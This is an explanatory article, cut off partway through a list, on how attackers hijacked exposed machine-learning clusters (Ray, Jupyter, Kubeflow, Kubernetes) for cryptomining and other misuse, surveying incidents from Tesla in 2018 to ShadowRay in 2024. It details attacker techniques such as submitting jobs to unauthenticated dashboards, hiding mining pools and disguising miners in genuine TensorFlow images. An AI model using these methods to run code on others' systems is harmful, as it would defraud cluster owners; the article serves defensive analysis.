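# Hijacking of exposed machine-learning clusters for illicit workloads

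## Machine-learning clusters and how they come to be open to strangers

Since at least 2018, attackers have taken over groups of computers bought or rented for machine learning and run their own programs on them, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. This usually takes little skill, because the software that controls the machines accepts instructions from anyone on the internet without a password. Most of the evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against such attacks, so what each company counted, and how, matters for every figure.

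Training or running a large AI model is mostly arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel, and an accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. In these attacks the accelerators are nearly always graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, such as the A100 and H100, which are common in data centres. The largest models do not fit into the memory of one machine, so owners join several machines, called nodes, into a cluster that they run as one system.

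Cluster software saves a researcher from having to log in to each of a hundred nodes, copy a program across and start it by hand. It accepts a job, finds nodes with free capacity, starts the program there and keeps track of it. It takes jobs over the network because the researcher is usually on a laptop somewhere else.

### Ray, Jupyter and Kubernetes

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that spreads Python programs over many machines. A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes, according to Ray's *Key Concepts*. The head node assigns work and runs an autoscaler, which tries to add worker nodes when jobs request more resources than the cluster has. A stranger's job can therefore, in principle, make the cluster larger as well as use its existing machines.

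The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page for monitoring and managing the cluster, on port 8265. (A port is a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections.) The Jobs API, which other programs use to submit work, runs alongside the dashboard. Each submission contains a command to run and a description of the files and packages it needs. According to the Ray documentation on jobs, a sender can submit a job from outside the cluster, and the job keeps running after the sender disconnects.

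Ray places no limit on what the command does. Its developers warn in Ray's *Security* that anyone who can reach the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client can run any code on the cluster, and that operators must keep strangers out by other means. Ray had no login of its own until November 2025, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged on Anyscale's behalf in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Anyscale and outside researchers disagreed about whether the lack of a login was a flaw or a design choice.

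Ray 2.52 added optional token authentication, which requires every request to carry a shared secret. Version 2.59 turned it on by default for clusters that a script starts on one machine, but an operator who starts a head node by hand without a token still gets an open cluster and a warning, according to Ray's guide to the feature. According to the documentation for version 2.61, token authentication is the default everywhere, and a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has turned authentication off. These changes do not protect clusters that still run older versions.

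Jupyter is a simpler tool, a notebook in a web browser. The user types a few lines of code into a box, the server runs them, and the result appears underneath. If the server has GPUs, the code can use them. Jupyter's developers state that "access to the Jupyter Server means access to running arbitrary code". Unlike Ray for most of its history, Jupyter requires authentication by default. The server generates a token each time it starts and requires visitors to supply it, so an open Jupyter server is usually one whose owner turned this check off.

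Kubernetes works one level lower. It starts and supervises containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Users and programs give it orders through its API server. One kind of order, called a DaemonSet, places a copy of a container on every node. Administrators use it for tasks such as log collection, but an attacker can also use it to run a miner on every node. *Kubernetes Exposed*, by Aqua Security, which sells container security software, describes a mining campaign that spread through clusters this way, with a single call to the API server for each cluster.

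Kubeflow adds a machine-learning layer on top of Kubernetes, with its own dashboard for starting training jobs and notebooks. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes two ways a visitor to that dashboard can run code on the cluster. The visitor can start a notebook server from a container image of their choice, even one that doesn't contain a notebook. They can also open a real notebook and write code in it, which runs under an account that, by default, can start more containers in its own section of the cluster.

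These tools often run on top of one another. Ray can run inside Kubernetes, where each Ray node is a group of containers, and Kubeflow starts Jupyter servers. An owner may secure the Kubernetes API properly and still leave open a notebook running inside the cluster.

These systems all exist to run code that someone submits, so the usual vocabulary of hacking fits them badly. A visitor can run programs on an ordinary website's server only if something malfunctions, whereas a job server runs submitted programs by design. If it doesn't require a password, anyone who can connect to it can run code on it.

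### How the control software becomes reachable

Most of this software is not reachable from the internet when first installed. Some of it requires no login because its developers never meant outsiders to reach it, a pattern that Microsoft's *Exposed sensitive interfaces* describes for Kubeflow and the Kubernetes dashboard, among others. Strangers can get in when an owner makes the software easier to reach without adding a login.

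The simplest way to open a cluster to outside connections is to change the address on which a program listens. A machine has several network interfaces, including the loopback interface, which only programs on the same machine can use. A program can listen on that one alone or on all of them. A user who checked a running Ray cluster reported in *Cannot connect to cluster other than using loopback address on head node*, a thread on Ray's forum, that port 8265, the dashboard's port, answered only on the loopback interface. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, by Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, therefore goes too far in stating that the dashboard always listens on all interfaces.

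But it is easy to switch from one setting to the other, and Ray's own community has pointed people towards doing so. The Ray documentation tells users who run Ray in a Docker container that they must set the dashboard's address, and its example uses the setting for all interfaces. In another forum thread, *Accessing Ray Dashboard from another machine*, a user who wanted to view the dashboard from a second laptop got the same advice, with authentication as an afterthought. A firewall can still shield a machine that listens on all interfaces from the internet, but it is then the only protection left, and not everyone who runs Ray controls the firewall. One user in *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster* pointed out that a firewall rule would need administrator rights they did not have.

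The term "port forwarding" causes some confusion because it covers both a safe practice and an unsafe one. Forwarding through an encrypted login session, which the Ray documentation on the dashboard recommends, makes the dashboard available only on the user's own laptop. Forwarding a port from a public address to the cluster opens it to anyone who can reach that address. The safe kind can become unsafe through a Kubernetes tool, a small proxy that runs on an administrator's workstation and passes requests to the cluster with that administrator's credentials. Aqua Security explains that if the administrator configures the proxy to accept requests from any address, anyone who can reach the workstation can act with the administrator's rights. The company found this to be one of the two most common mistakes in the open clusters it examined, and noted that several tutorials recommend the proxy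 without mentioning the danger.

Many owners copy their settings instead of choosing them. Open-source projects publish ready-made deployment templates (for Kubernetes, "Helm charts") so that newcomers can get the software running in minutes. For *The Risk of Default Configuration*, Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for templates that give an application a public address, then installed the popular ones in a test environment. Most had at least some password protection. A small group had none, or came with a fixed username and password, and a few let any visitor register an account. Both researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a product that looks for such settings, but anyone can repeat their test.

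A year later Microsoft (2026) described a worse case in Mage AI, a tool for building data and AI pipelines. Its official template put the application on the internet with no login, and visitors could run shell commands with what amounted to administrator rights over the whole cluster. Attackers were already exploiting this setup. Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default.

Other owners remove protection that the software had. Jupyter's settings allow an empty token and an empty password, though its developers advise against this unless something else controls access. Kubernetes operators can similarly grant rights to the "anonymous user", the identity that the API server assigns to anyone who has not logged in. That user can normally do almost nothing, but Aqua Security found clusters whose operators had given it an administrator's role, the more common of the two mistakes Aqua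 described. Microsoft believed that some Kubeflow users had opened the dashboard to the internet just to avoid tunnelling through the Kubernetes API, which is the proper way to reach it.

### Mining, and which chips it uses

Mining appeals to people who hijack machines because it turns computing power into money without a customer or anyone asking where the power came from. A coin that relies on "proof of work" rewards whoever first solves a puzzle. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that the miner feeds data through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random, and hopes for an output that begins with a required number of zero bits. If an attempt fails, the miner can do no better than try again with slightly different data. If the puzzle requires *k* zero bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so a solution takes 2<sup>*k*</sup>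 attempts on average, or about a million for 20 bits. The number of attempts per second is called the hash rate.

A single miner might wait years for a reward, so most join a mining pool, which combines the efforts of many miners and pays each according to its share of the work. The pool measures that share by setting an easier puzzle and counting the answers each miner submits. If the puzzle requires 12 zero bits, which takes 4,096 attempts on average, a miner that submits 1,000 answers in ten minutes has made roughly 4.1 million attempts, a hash rate of about 6,800 per second. Payment goes to a wallet, an account identified by a long string of characters, and the attacker has to give the mining program the pool's address and an identifier for the account to credit. Investigators who find these settings on a hijacked machine can look up the account's figures if the pool publishes them, as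 many do. Oligo Security traced one attacker to a pool's public leaderboard in this way. Investigators who know which kind of chip was used can then estimate the number of chips by dividing the account's hash rate by the known rate of one chip.

That proviso matters because coins differ in the hardware that suits them. Monero, the coin that appears most often in these attacks, uses an algorithm called RandomX, which its developers designed for ordinary processors (CPUs). For every hash, the miner must generate and run a series of random programs, with 16,384 reads from scattered places in a table of about two gigabytes. CPUs handle unpredictable instructions well. GPUs are fast when thousands of small cores do the same thing to different data, and RandomX involves little work of that kind. According to the RandomX design notes, the algorithm favors CPUs because they are more widely available,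 which lets more people take part. Zephyr, a smaller coin derived from Monero, uses the same algorithm.

Other coins, such as Ravencoin, suit GPUs, according to a table in *RandomX*, a guide on a personal website. Monero itself switched to RandomX only in November 2019, according to CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm*. GPUs were the best hardware for mining it under its previous algorithm, as the university thesis *Cryptonight Gpu Mining Efficiency* argued at the time. A Monero miner found on a GPU cluster in 2018 may therefore well have used the GPUs. One found in 2024 suggests that the attacker was using the CPUs, which in a GPU server tend to be large and have plenty of memory. The accelerators would have sat idle or continued the owner's work, so the owner's losses would include hardly any accelerator time.

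### Exposed, vulnerable, compromised, working

The machine counts in reports of these attacks refer to at least four different things. A machine is exposed if it answers connections from the public internet. It is vulnerable if it would also let an outsider run code, which for this software mostly means that it requires no password or that the password is worthless. It is compromised once an outsider has run code on it. It is working for the attacker only while the attacker's program is using its chips.

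The number of clusters that strangers can reach can be far larger than the number they can exploit. The security company Wiz notes that a Kubernetes API that answers strangers is not a problem in itself, since the standard services of Google and Amazon do so by default and give strangers almost no rights. Aqua Security's first search returned about three million Kubernetes hosts. When the company narrowed the search to API servers that an attacker could exploit, it found 120 addresses at first and about 20 more each week, reaching just over 350 in three months. At least 60% of those had been breached and had an active campaign on them.

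This account is unusually clear, but its figures still need careful reading. The 350 are addresses, although the article also refers to 350 organisations and individuals. Most of the clusters were open for only a few hours, which means that far fewer than 350 were open at once. Of the clusters, 85% had one to three nodes, and the article does not report how many contained a GPU. Oligo Security's article is harder to use because it counts different things in different places. Its title describes thousands of servers as compromised, its opening describes thousands of companies and servers as exposed, and its body counts hundreds of compromised clusters. Hundreds of clusters could contain thousands of nodes, but the article does not establish that they did.

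An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. A laboratory runs a Ray cluster of ten nodes with eight GPUs each. Three nodes can be reached from the internet: the head node, whose dashboard has no password, and two workers with Jupyter servers that require a token. An attacker submits a job through the dashboard, and Ray runs it on the head node and six workers. The program copies some credentials and stops on three of these seven nodes, mines Monero with the CPUs on two, and mines Ravencoin with all eight GPUs on each of the other two.

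| Count | What an investigator must observe | Nodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | An answer to a connection from the internet | 3 |
| Vulnerable | A service that would run a stranger's code | 1 |
| Compromised | Traces of an outsider's code on the machine | 7 |
| Working for the attacker | The attacker's program using the chips | 4, of which 2 with GPUs |

Each count is not necessarily smaller than the one above it, because one open head node gives access to workers that no internet scan can detect. A scan could therefore understate the damage here, while a tally of compromised nodes would overstate it. If the mining lasts a day, the attacker has diverted 2 × 8 × 24 = 384 accelerator-hours, which is the number of accelerators used for mining multiplied by the hours they were used. Someone who knew only that an intruder had got into a cluster with 80 GPUs, and assumed that all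 of them were mining, would calculate 1,920 accelerator-hours. Published estimates of the losses depend on assumptions of this sort.

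## Kubernetes and Jupyter intrusions, 2018 to 2025

The first case to attract wide attention involved an ordinary Amazon Web Services account belonging to Tesla. In January 2018 researchers at RedLock, a start-up that sold cloud security software, found credentials for the account open to the internet and tried to identify its owner. Somebody was already using the account to mine cryptocurrency. Hackett (2018), in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency*, quoted RedLock's chief executive, Varun Badhwar, as saying "we weren't the first to get to it".

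### From open consoles to Kubeflow

The intruders got in through Tesla's Kubernetes console, a web page for managing the cluster, which had no password. According to RedLock, the console also exposed credentials for Tesla's Amazon account, which an intruder could use to read Tesla's private stored data. Badhwar told Hackett that this data included telemetry, mapping and vehicle servicing information.

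It is unclear where the mining ran. The SSL Store's *Tesla gets Crypto-jacked, Cloud used to mine cryptocurrency*, which draws on RedLock's report, places it in one of the cluster's pods. (A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, usually one container or a few related ones.) Badhwar said that somebody had launched "instances", Amazon's word for rented virtual machines. Launching new machines would have added to Tesla's bill, while mining in an existing pod would have used capacity the company already paid for. Neither account says how many machines were involved.

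To avoid detection, the intruders ran their own mining pool instead of joining a public one, hid its address behind the content delivery network Cloudflare, and used an unusual port. CPU usage on the console was not very high, and RedLock concluded that they had probably throttled the miner on purpose. Because the pool was private, nobody could look up the account's hash rate and use it to estimate the hardware involved. RedLock did not know how much the intruders had mined or how long they had had access. Tesla fixed the problem about two business days after the warning and said that the impact seemed limited to test cars used inside the company. These accounts give no evidence that the cluster had GPUs or ran machine learning.

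RedLock had also found hundreds of Kubernetes consoles without passwords in 2017, and similar mining at the insurer Aviva and the security company Gemalto. Its claim that 8% of organisations had suffered cryptojacking is harder to use because the press release omits how many organisations RedLock examined and how it chose them.

Microsoft's *Detect largescale cryptocurrency mining attack against Kubernetes clusters*, from April 2020, describes a Monero miner that appeared on tens of clusters within two hours. The attacker deployed it through the account that the Kubernetes dashboard uses. They could have found the dashboard exposed to the internet, reached it from a container they already controlled, or logged in with real credentials. Microsoft concluded that the dashboards were exposed because its alert for exposed dashboards had triggered on some of the clusters. The alerts are decent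 evidence for those clusters, but applying the same explanation to the rest is an extrapolation.

The attackers configured each cluster to run ten copies of the miner. On a small cluster, several copies would have shared a node, so the number of infected containers would be a poor measure of how many machines were mining.

Microsoft did not connect those clusters with any particular kind of work. In the same month, it noticed another miner on tens of clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow, the machine-learning layer for Kubernetes. Microsoft had not seen an attack aimed at Kubeflow before. It inferred that Kubeflow was the way in because most of the affected clusters ran it and because a section of the cluster named "anonymous" appeared widely in the attack. Kubeflow offers that name by default on a first visit, so it could have come from either an intruder clicking through the welcome page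 or an owner accepting the default.

Microsoft's summary of the attack suggests that the attacker started the miner from a real notebook, but no published record from a victim's cluster confirms this.

Microsoft called machine-learning clusters a perfect target for miners because their nodes are often powerful and in some cases have GPUs. This attacker probably mined on CPUs, however, because the program was XMRig, a popular Monero miner, and five months earlier Monero had switched to an algorithm that favors CPUs. Microsoft did not report how many of the affected clusters had GPUs. It could see only clusters on its Azure cloud, and it was monitoring thousands of them at the time, so the tens of affected clusters were a small share.

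### A GPU miner in a genuine TensorFlow container

The attackers, or others like them, returned in May 2021 with a better plan. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes a burst of new pods on many clusters at the same time. Yossi Weizman of Microsoft concluded from the timing that the attackers had scanned for open dashboards in advance and kept a list.

This time the attackers used Kubeflow's pipelines. A pipeline is a series of steps, such as cleaning data, training a model and testing it, and each step runs in its own container. Whoever defines the pipeline chooses the container image for each step and what the container does when it starts. The attackers used the dashboard to define a pipeline whose steps were mining programs, and Kubeflow ran it like any other job.

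The attackers used official container images of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Administrators expect to see TensorFlow on a machine-learning cluster, and tools that block unknown images will allow it. The only sign of mining was the command each container ran at startup. The Record's *Microsoft ML infrastructure under attack from cryptomining gangs again* (2021) describes the library itself as modified to mine, which doesn't match Weizman's account of genuine images.

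One of the two images was TensorFlow's GPU version, which had the second advantage of including the NVIDIA software that programs need to use the GPU. The attackers first ran a container that gathered information about the CPU and GPU. They then started at least two pods on each cluster, one running XMRig on the CPUs and another running Ethminer, which mines Ethereum on GPUs. Ethereum could still be mined in 2021 because it used proof of work until September 2022.

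This is much better evidence of interest in GPUs than the 2020 attack offers, because the attackers deployed a program that was useless without them. It still does not show that GPUs did any mining. Weizman reported a GPU pod on every cluster, but probably not every open Kubeflow cluster had GPUs. The attackers may have deployed the same two miners everywhere and let the GPU miner fail on clusters without GPUs. Weizman did not report the number of clusters, the GPU models or the hash rate. The attackers were still taking over new clusters when Microsoft published the report on 8 June, about two weeks after the burst, but this does not show how long any one cluster was mining.

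Weizman told The Record that the new attacks looked like a continuation of the 2020 campaign, which had peaked that June and subsided after Microsoft's warning. The warning may have prompted owners to close their dashboards, though the timing alone does not prove it. In a report on another interface that administrators had exposed to the internet, Microsoft listed misconfigured services among the most common ways attackers get into Kubernetes clusters.

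OpenMetadata, a catalogue in which organisations keep track of their data, is an exception to that pattern because the software itself was flawed. Its vulnerabilities, which became public on 15 March 2024, let an outsider bypass the login and run code on any version older than 1.3.1. According to Microsoft's *Attackers exploiting new critical OpenMetadata vulnerabilities on Kubernetes clusters* (2024), attackers were using them by the beginning of April. Owners who had set a password were still at risk, and had a little over two weeks to install the update.

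The rest of the attack was conventional. The intruders made the container contact an outside service to confirm that their code was running and could reach the internet. They checked the hardware and operating system and read the container's settings, which for OpenMetadata may include passwords to other services. Then they downloaded a miner from a server in China, started it, deleted their initial files, and scheduled tasks to keep their code running. They also left the victims a personal note. The server held mining programs for both Windows and Linux, which suggests that the group mined on any machine it could get into and had no special interest in data or AI systems. Microsoft did not identify the coin or the kind of chip, or say how many clusters were affected.

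Weizman also co-wrote the OpenMetadata report and, according to The Record, discovered the 2020 Kubeflow campaign. Much of what is known about mining on machine-learning clusters in these years therefore comes from one research group at one cloud provider. A lack of reports from that group for a given year is weak evidence that no such mining occurred.

### Supercomputers entered with stolen logins

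In the same spring as the first Kubeflow attack, intruders also broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. These machines required a login, but the intruders had stolen credentials.

Researchers usually log in to a supercomputer over SSH, an encrypted connection, and many use a key instead of a password. The private half of the key is a file, which its owner may or may not protect with a passphrase. People who need a lot of computing power tend to have accounts at several centres, and SSH keeps a list of the machines each user has connected to. An intruder in one account may therefore find both an unprotected key and a list of machines where it might work. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, calls the files that record those connections "the answer to a villain's prayer". He points out that an administrator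 cannot tell whether a user's private key is properly protected on the user's own machine.

The best-known victim was ARCHER, the British national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which had 118,080 processor cores according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). Its operators learned of the intrusion after the Jülich centre in Germany warned the German branch of Cray, the manufacturer. That branch warned Cray's British branch, which recognised the traces on ARCHER. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) dates the incident from 11 to 21 May. During that time the operators replaced every user's password and key and restored the local file systems to their state before the break-in. Afterwards users needed both a key and a password to log in. Users' self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May,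 mostly because all of them had to set up their logins again.

Bath's own machine, Balena, was far smaller, with about 3,000 cores. Bath received the first warning late on 11 May, in an email whose subject line Davenport calls weak, and some of the team's later messages about the incident went to spam folders. The team took Balena offline on the afternoon of 13 May and brought it back on 22 May. It treated 3 May as the start of the attack when deciding whose passwords to change. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* also lists systems at Jülich, the Leibniz centre near Munich, Dresden, five clusters in the bwHPC network, and the Swiss national centre.

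It is doubtful that all of these intrusions were for mining. The claim goes back to the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, which described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated". The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) quotes the team's alert as describing a group that was after CPU mining, and the coin was Monero. In a later, more cautious statement (2020), EGI mentioned mining malware "in some instances" and said there was so far no evidence of any effect on its own data centres. CryptoSlate noted that none of the universities' announcements had confirmed a miner. The University of Edinburgh told reporters that the accounts of mining on ARCHER were incorrect.

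Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) helps explain the disagreement. In EGI's first incident, the hijacked machines communicated with a mining pool server, probably the attackers' own. The tools found at British and German sites, one for gaining full control of a machine and one for wiping the logs, belong to the second incident. British sites circulated digital fingerprints of two such files on 13 May, and the log wiper's fingerprint also appears in Cado's list. The case for mining in Britain therefore depends on whether the same people were behind both incidents. Cado thought this likely because both involved logins from the same compromised machine in Kraków, and servers linked to the attacks had used the same security certificate.

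Even if Cado is right, the people who mined on some machines may have wanted others for something else. Davenport and some colleagues suspected that the mining was camouflage. At Bath they found signs that the intruders had made preparations, but could not tell whether anything had been taken. Davenport wrote six years later that the unclassified research community still did not know how the intruders had gained full control of the machines. There is good evidence of mining on some European machines, but little of mining on ARCHER or Balena.

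The victims published dates, names and the effects on their users, which almost no company in these cases has done, though nobody published how many processors mined or for how many hours. Universities have thousands of users who notice when a machine goes offline, and ARCHER's operators had to send their funder a quarterly report. A company, however, can close an open dashboard that has hosted a miner for a month without telling anyone.

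### Notebooks, and what attackers do with them

Most of the Jupyter evidence comes from honeypots, machines that researchers leave open as bait and then watch. Honeypots can record an attack in great detail, but not how many real owners suffered the same attack or what hardware they had.

Qubitstrike, which Cado reported in October 2023, is typical. The attackers looked for open Jupyter notebooks and used them to install XMRig and a program that hid it from the machine's owner. Anvilogic's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Under Threat of "Qubitstrike" Cryptojacking Campaign* (2023) reports that the attack took place on a Cado honeypot. According to Vumetric's *Qubitstrike attacks rootkit Jupyter Linux servers to steal credentials* (2023), the attackers first checked which CPU the server had, to judge how well it would mine Monero.

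The attackers also searched the machine for credentials to cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's. Data scientists often keep these near their notebooks, which need them to fetch data. Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* records attempts to use the stolen credentials, and the malware could also spread to other machines over SSH. The theft can harm the owner more than the mining does, because a thief with sufficient rights can rent new machines, including ones with GPUs, on the owner's account and keep using them after the owner closes the notebook.

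In November 2024, Aqua Security's researchers found intruders on their Jupyter honeypots who wanted to pirate live sports broadcasts rather than use the servers for computation. The intruders captured the broadcasts with FFmpeg, a common tool for recording and converting video, and sent them to their own servers. FFmpeg is harmless in itself, and the researchers came across it while searching their honeypot records for unusual activity, according to CyberInsider's *Hackers exploit misconfigured servers for illegal sports streaming*. CyberScoop identifies one of the broadcasts as the Champions League match between Shakhtar Donetsk and Young Boys on 6 November.

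The pirates made their money from advertising on their own channels. SecurityWeek describes the hijacked server as a go-between for the legitimate streaming service and the illegal broadcast. The attackers mainly took a network connection and the use of someone else's internet address. Relaying a video stream takes some processing but doesn't require a GPU. Aqua's Assaf Morag compared the attack to cryptojacking. The method is similar, since in both cases the attackers run an ordinary program on a machine they don't pay for, but the owner's loss is different. An owner who monitored only GPU use would not have detected the streaming.

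Attackers also sought bandwidth in Panamorfi, a campaign from the same year. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) that attackers were using open notebooks to flood other people's servers with connection requests until they stopped responding. The attackers controlled the flood through a Discord channel.

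Attackers continued to mine cryptocurrency. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a campaign against open notebooks on Windows and Linux, with a miner that could handle several cryptocurrencies. Koske, Linux malware that Aqua Security reported later in 2025, also got in through open Jupyter servers. It carried miners for CPUs and GPUs and ran whichever suited the hardware it found, whereas the Kubeflow attackers of 2021 had needed one container to look for GPUs and another to use them. Koske's developers evidently expected some open notebooks to have GPUs behind them, but the malware's design does not show how often this was true.

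### How little of this involved known GPUs

The table covers the cases with real victims. It leaves out the Jupyter attacks, for which the evidence comes mostly from honeypots or the malware itself.

| Case | Way in | Machines reported | Evidence of GPU mining | Duration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2018 | Console without a password | No count | None | RedLock did not know |
| Kubernetes dashboards, April 2020 | Dashboards, probably open to the internet | Tens of clusters | None; Monero miner | None |
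| Kubeflow, 2020 | Dashboards open to the internet | Tens of clusters | None; Monero miner | None |
| European supercomputers, 2020 | Stolen logins | Named centres; no count of mining nodes | None; CPU mining in some instances | For Bath, attack from about 3 May, machine offline on 13 May |
| Kubeflow, 2021 | Dashboards open to the internet | No count | GPU miner sent to every cluster | None |
| OpenMetadata, 2024 | Newly published software flaws | No count | None | None |

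Of the six cases, only the 2021 Kubeflow campaign put a GPU miner on clusters that belonged to real owners, and no report identified the GPU model. None of the cases documents an attacker using an A100 or H100. The early cases predate the A100, which NVIDIA announced in May 2020.

How investigators found these attacks partly explains the gap. Microsoft recognised the miners from container images, start-up commands and the accounts that issued them. These records show which program ran and when it started. Investigators need readings from the node or figures from the mining pool to tell whether a GPU was busy and for how long, and Microsoft did not publish either.

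The attackers searched for interfaces that would accept commands, and in most of these cases there is no sign that they sorted the results by hardware. They could run programs through Kubeflow and Jupyter without a password, as others had done through Tesla's console in 2018. XMRig earns at least a little on almost any server, so someone who installs it wherever they can has little need to know which machines contain expensive chips.

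## The ShadowRay attacks on Ray clusters, September 2023 to March 2024

Ray clusters were open to the same kind of attack as Kubeflow, but outside researchers warned Ray's developer, Anyscale, before anyone had reported an attack. Bishop Fox (2023), a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, sent Anyscale three findings on 28 August 2023. One was that Ray's dashboard and Ray Client, another way of sending work to a cluster, required no login, so a stranger could even delete other people's jobs.

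Protect AI, which runs a platform where researchers report flaws in AI software, already had reports of the other two findings, one from July 2022. It published the findings on 16 November 2023, near the end of the 90 days that Bishop Fox had given Anyscale. At the same time, it released attack code that relied on the missing login, but it did not list the missing login as a flaw. According to Bishop Fox, a researcher named Bryce Bearchell had sent the platform two reports about the missing login, but neither succeeded because Anyscale held that Ray was working as designed. Oligo Security credits Sierra Haex as well as Bishop Fox and Protect AI.

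By the end of November, the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers software flaws, had five entries for Ray. The first covered a bug that let a malformed web request run code. NVD's *CVE-2023-6020* and GitLab's *CVE-2023-6021* (2023) describe two more, which let a visitor read any file on the server. The fourth let a visitor make the Ray server fetch web pages, and Bishop Fox used it to obtain a test cluster's Amazon account credentials. Anyscale fixed these four, the last of them in Ray 2.8.1, released on 1 December. The fifth entry, CVE-2023-48022, covered the missing login. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the label "disputed", which means that somebody contests the entry and the CVE Program does not decide who is right.

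Bishop Fox initially swapped the CVE numbers for the missing authentication and the server-side request forgery flaw, then corrected them on 4 December. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* repeated the mistake. Readers of that article could have concluded that Ray 2.8.1 fixed CVE-2023-48022.

### Anyscale's case and Oligo's

Anyscale explained in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, the dashboard trusts everyone who can reach it, and the owner is responsible for keeping strangers out. By this reasoning, anyone who can send a request to the dashboard can already run code, so a bug that lets them do so by another route gives them no new ability. Anyscale therefore called even the four flaws it had fixed "bugs" rather than vulnerabilities, and it did not consider the missing login a bug at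 all.

The company had decided against adding a login because it feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the network around the cluster. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add one as a second layer of defence, which it did two years later.

Anyscale's reasoning about the four bugs is sound, but it also means that fixing them did little for an owner whose dashboard was open, because a stranger could still submit a job without the malformed request. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* pointed out in 2024 that a fully updated Ray 2.10.0 was still vulnerable unless the owner changed the default configuration. A login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs anonymously, which is how the attackers got in, though the worry about false confidence is reasonable in general.

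Oligo reported the attacks on 26 March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. It did not dispute that Ray worked as designed, but objected that the design relied on owners to be careful, while much of the material they copied from, including deployment templates on GitHub and Ray's own Kubernetes guide, led them to expose the dashboard. Some templates also installed Ray versions from before the December fixes, which left the other flaws unpatched too. The people in the industry with whom Oligo discussed the problem had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE entry, though Oligo did not say how many people it had asked. Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca made a similar complaint in VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but thousands were still exposed*, saying that the only protection for some critical components was a note on the last page of the documentation.

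Oligo also argued that scanners, which compare a company's software with lists of known flaws, could miss this one. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, according to Oligo, and Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) had no entry for the flaw. A security team that relied on such tools would have received no warning. Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability", which gave the attacks their name. Oligo also sells a product that monitors programs while they run, and presents it as the remedy for flaws that scanners miss.

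Vulnerability databases now list the flaw, but their entries are of limited help. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still carried the "disputed" flag after a revision in August 2026, and it lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox named. A scanner that followed this list strictly would pass version 2.10.0, which was just as open. GitLab's scanner now includes the flaw. However, a version number doesn't show whether a firewall protects the cluster, so a scanner that flagged every old version would also flag clusters that outsiders cannot reach.

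### What Anyscale did next

Anyscale responded quickly once Oligo showed it evidence of attacks, and Oligo thanked Anyscale's security team for cooperating. On 27 March, the day after Oligo's report, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster is exposed. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the owner runs a small script on a node, which lists the ports that Ray is using there and sends the list to an Anyscale server outside the cluster. The server tries to connect back to each port, and the owner gets a warning if any connection succeeds.

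Testing from outside the network is the right approach, because an owner who checks from inside cannot see what a stranger sees. But the tool can miss an exposed port or give a false alarm. A router may forward traffic from a differently numbered public port, in which case the server tries the wrong port and finds nothing. A warning means only that some service responded, because the tool does not check whether that service is Ray or whether it requires a login. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* incorrectly called the checker an authentication tool. It did not block anyone's access, and it could help only owners who already suspected a problem and ran it.

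Anyscale planned to build the same check into Ray 2.11, due in April. It also reserved the right to collect the addresses and open ports that users submitted, partly to learn how common the mistake was.

An Anyscale spokesperson told TechTarget that, as far as the company knew, no customer had reported malicious activity related to the flaw. This is weak evidence about the attacks, because the clusters Anyscale hosts for its customers require a login. The people at risk ran the free software themselves and had no particular reason to report anything to Anyscale.

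### From an open dashboard to a running miner

The attackers first had to find open dashboards. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, suggests in a case study that they could scan public addresses for them. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a copy of that case study, separates what attackers could do at each stage from what researchers saw. Oligo did not describe any scans, but it did find jobs that tested whether a cluster would run the attackers' code. Such a job made the cluster look up an internet name belonging to Interactsh, a free tool with legitimate uses in security testing. The look-up showed the attackers that their code had run and gave them the machine's address. They had written the code in base64, an encoding that is unreadable at a glance but that anyone can reverse.

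The rest of the attack also went through the Jobs API, and Oligo found the attackers' jobs in Ray's job history. That history is better evidence than an alert that a miner has started, because an investigator can read what the intruder tried to run and sometimes whether it worked.

The history shows, for example, that attackers read the file in which Linux stores users' password hashes, and did so successfully several times. (A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, from which an attacker may be able to work out the original by guessing.) For most of the other secrets, Oligo established only that they were within the attackers' reach. On the compromised clusters it found:

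- passwords for production databases, some of which would have let an intruder alter or encrypt the data;
- private SSH keys, which might also open other machines built from the same template;
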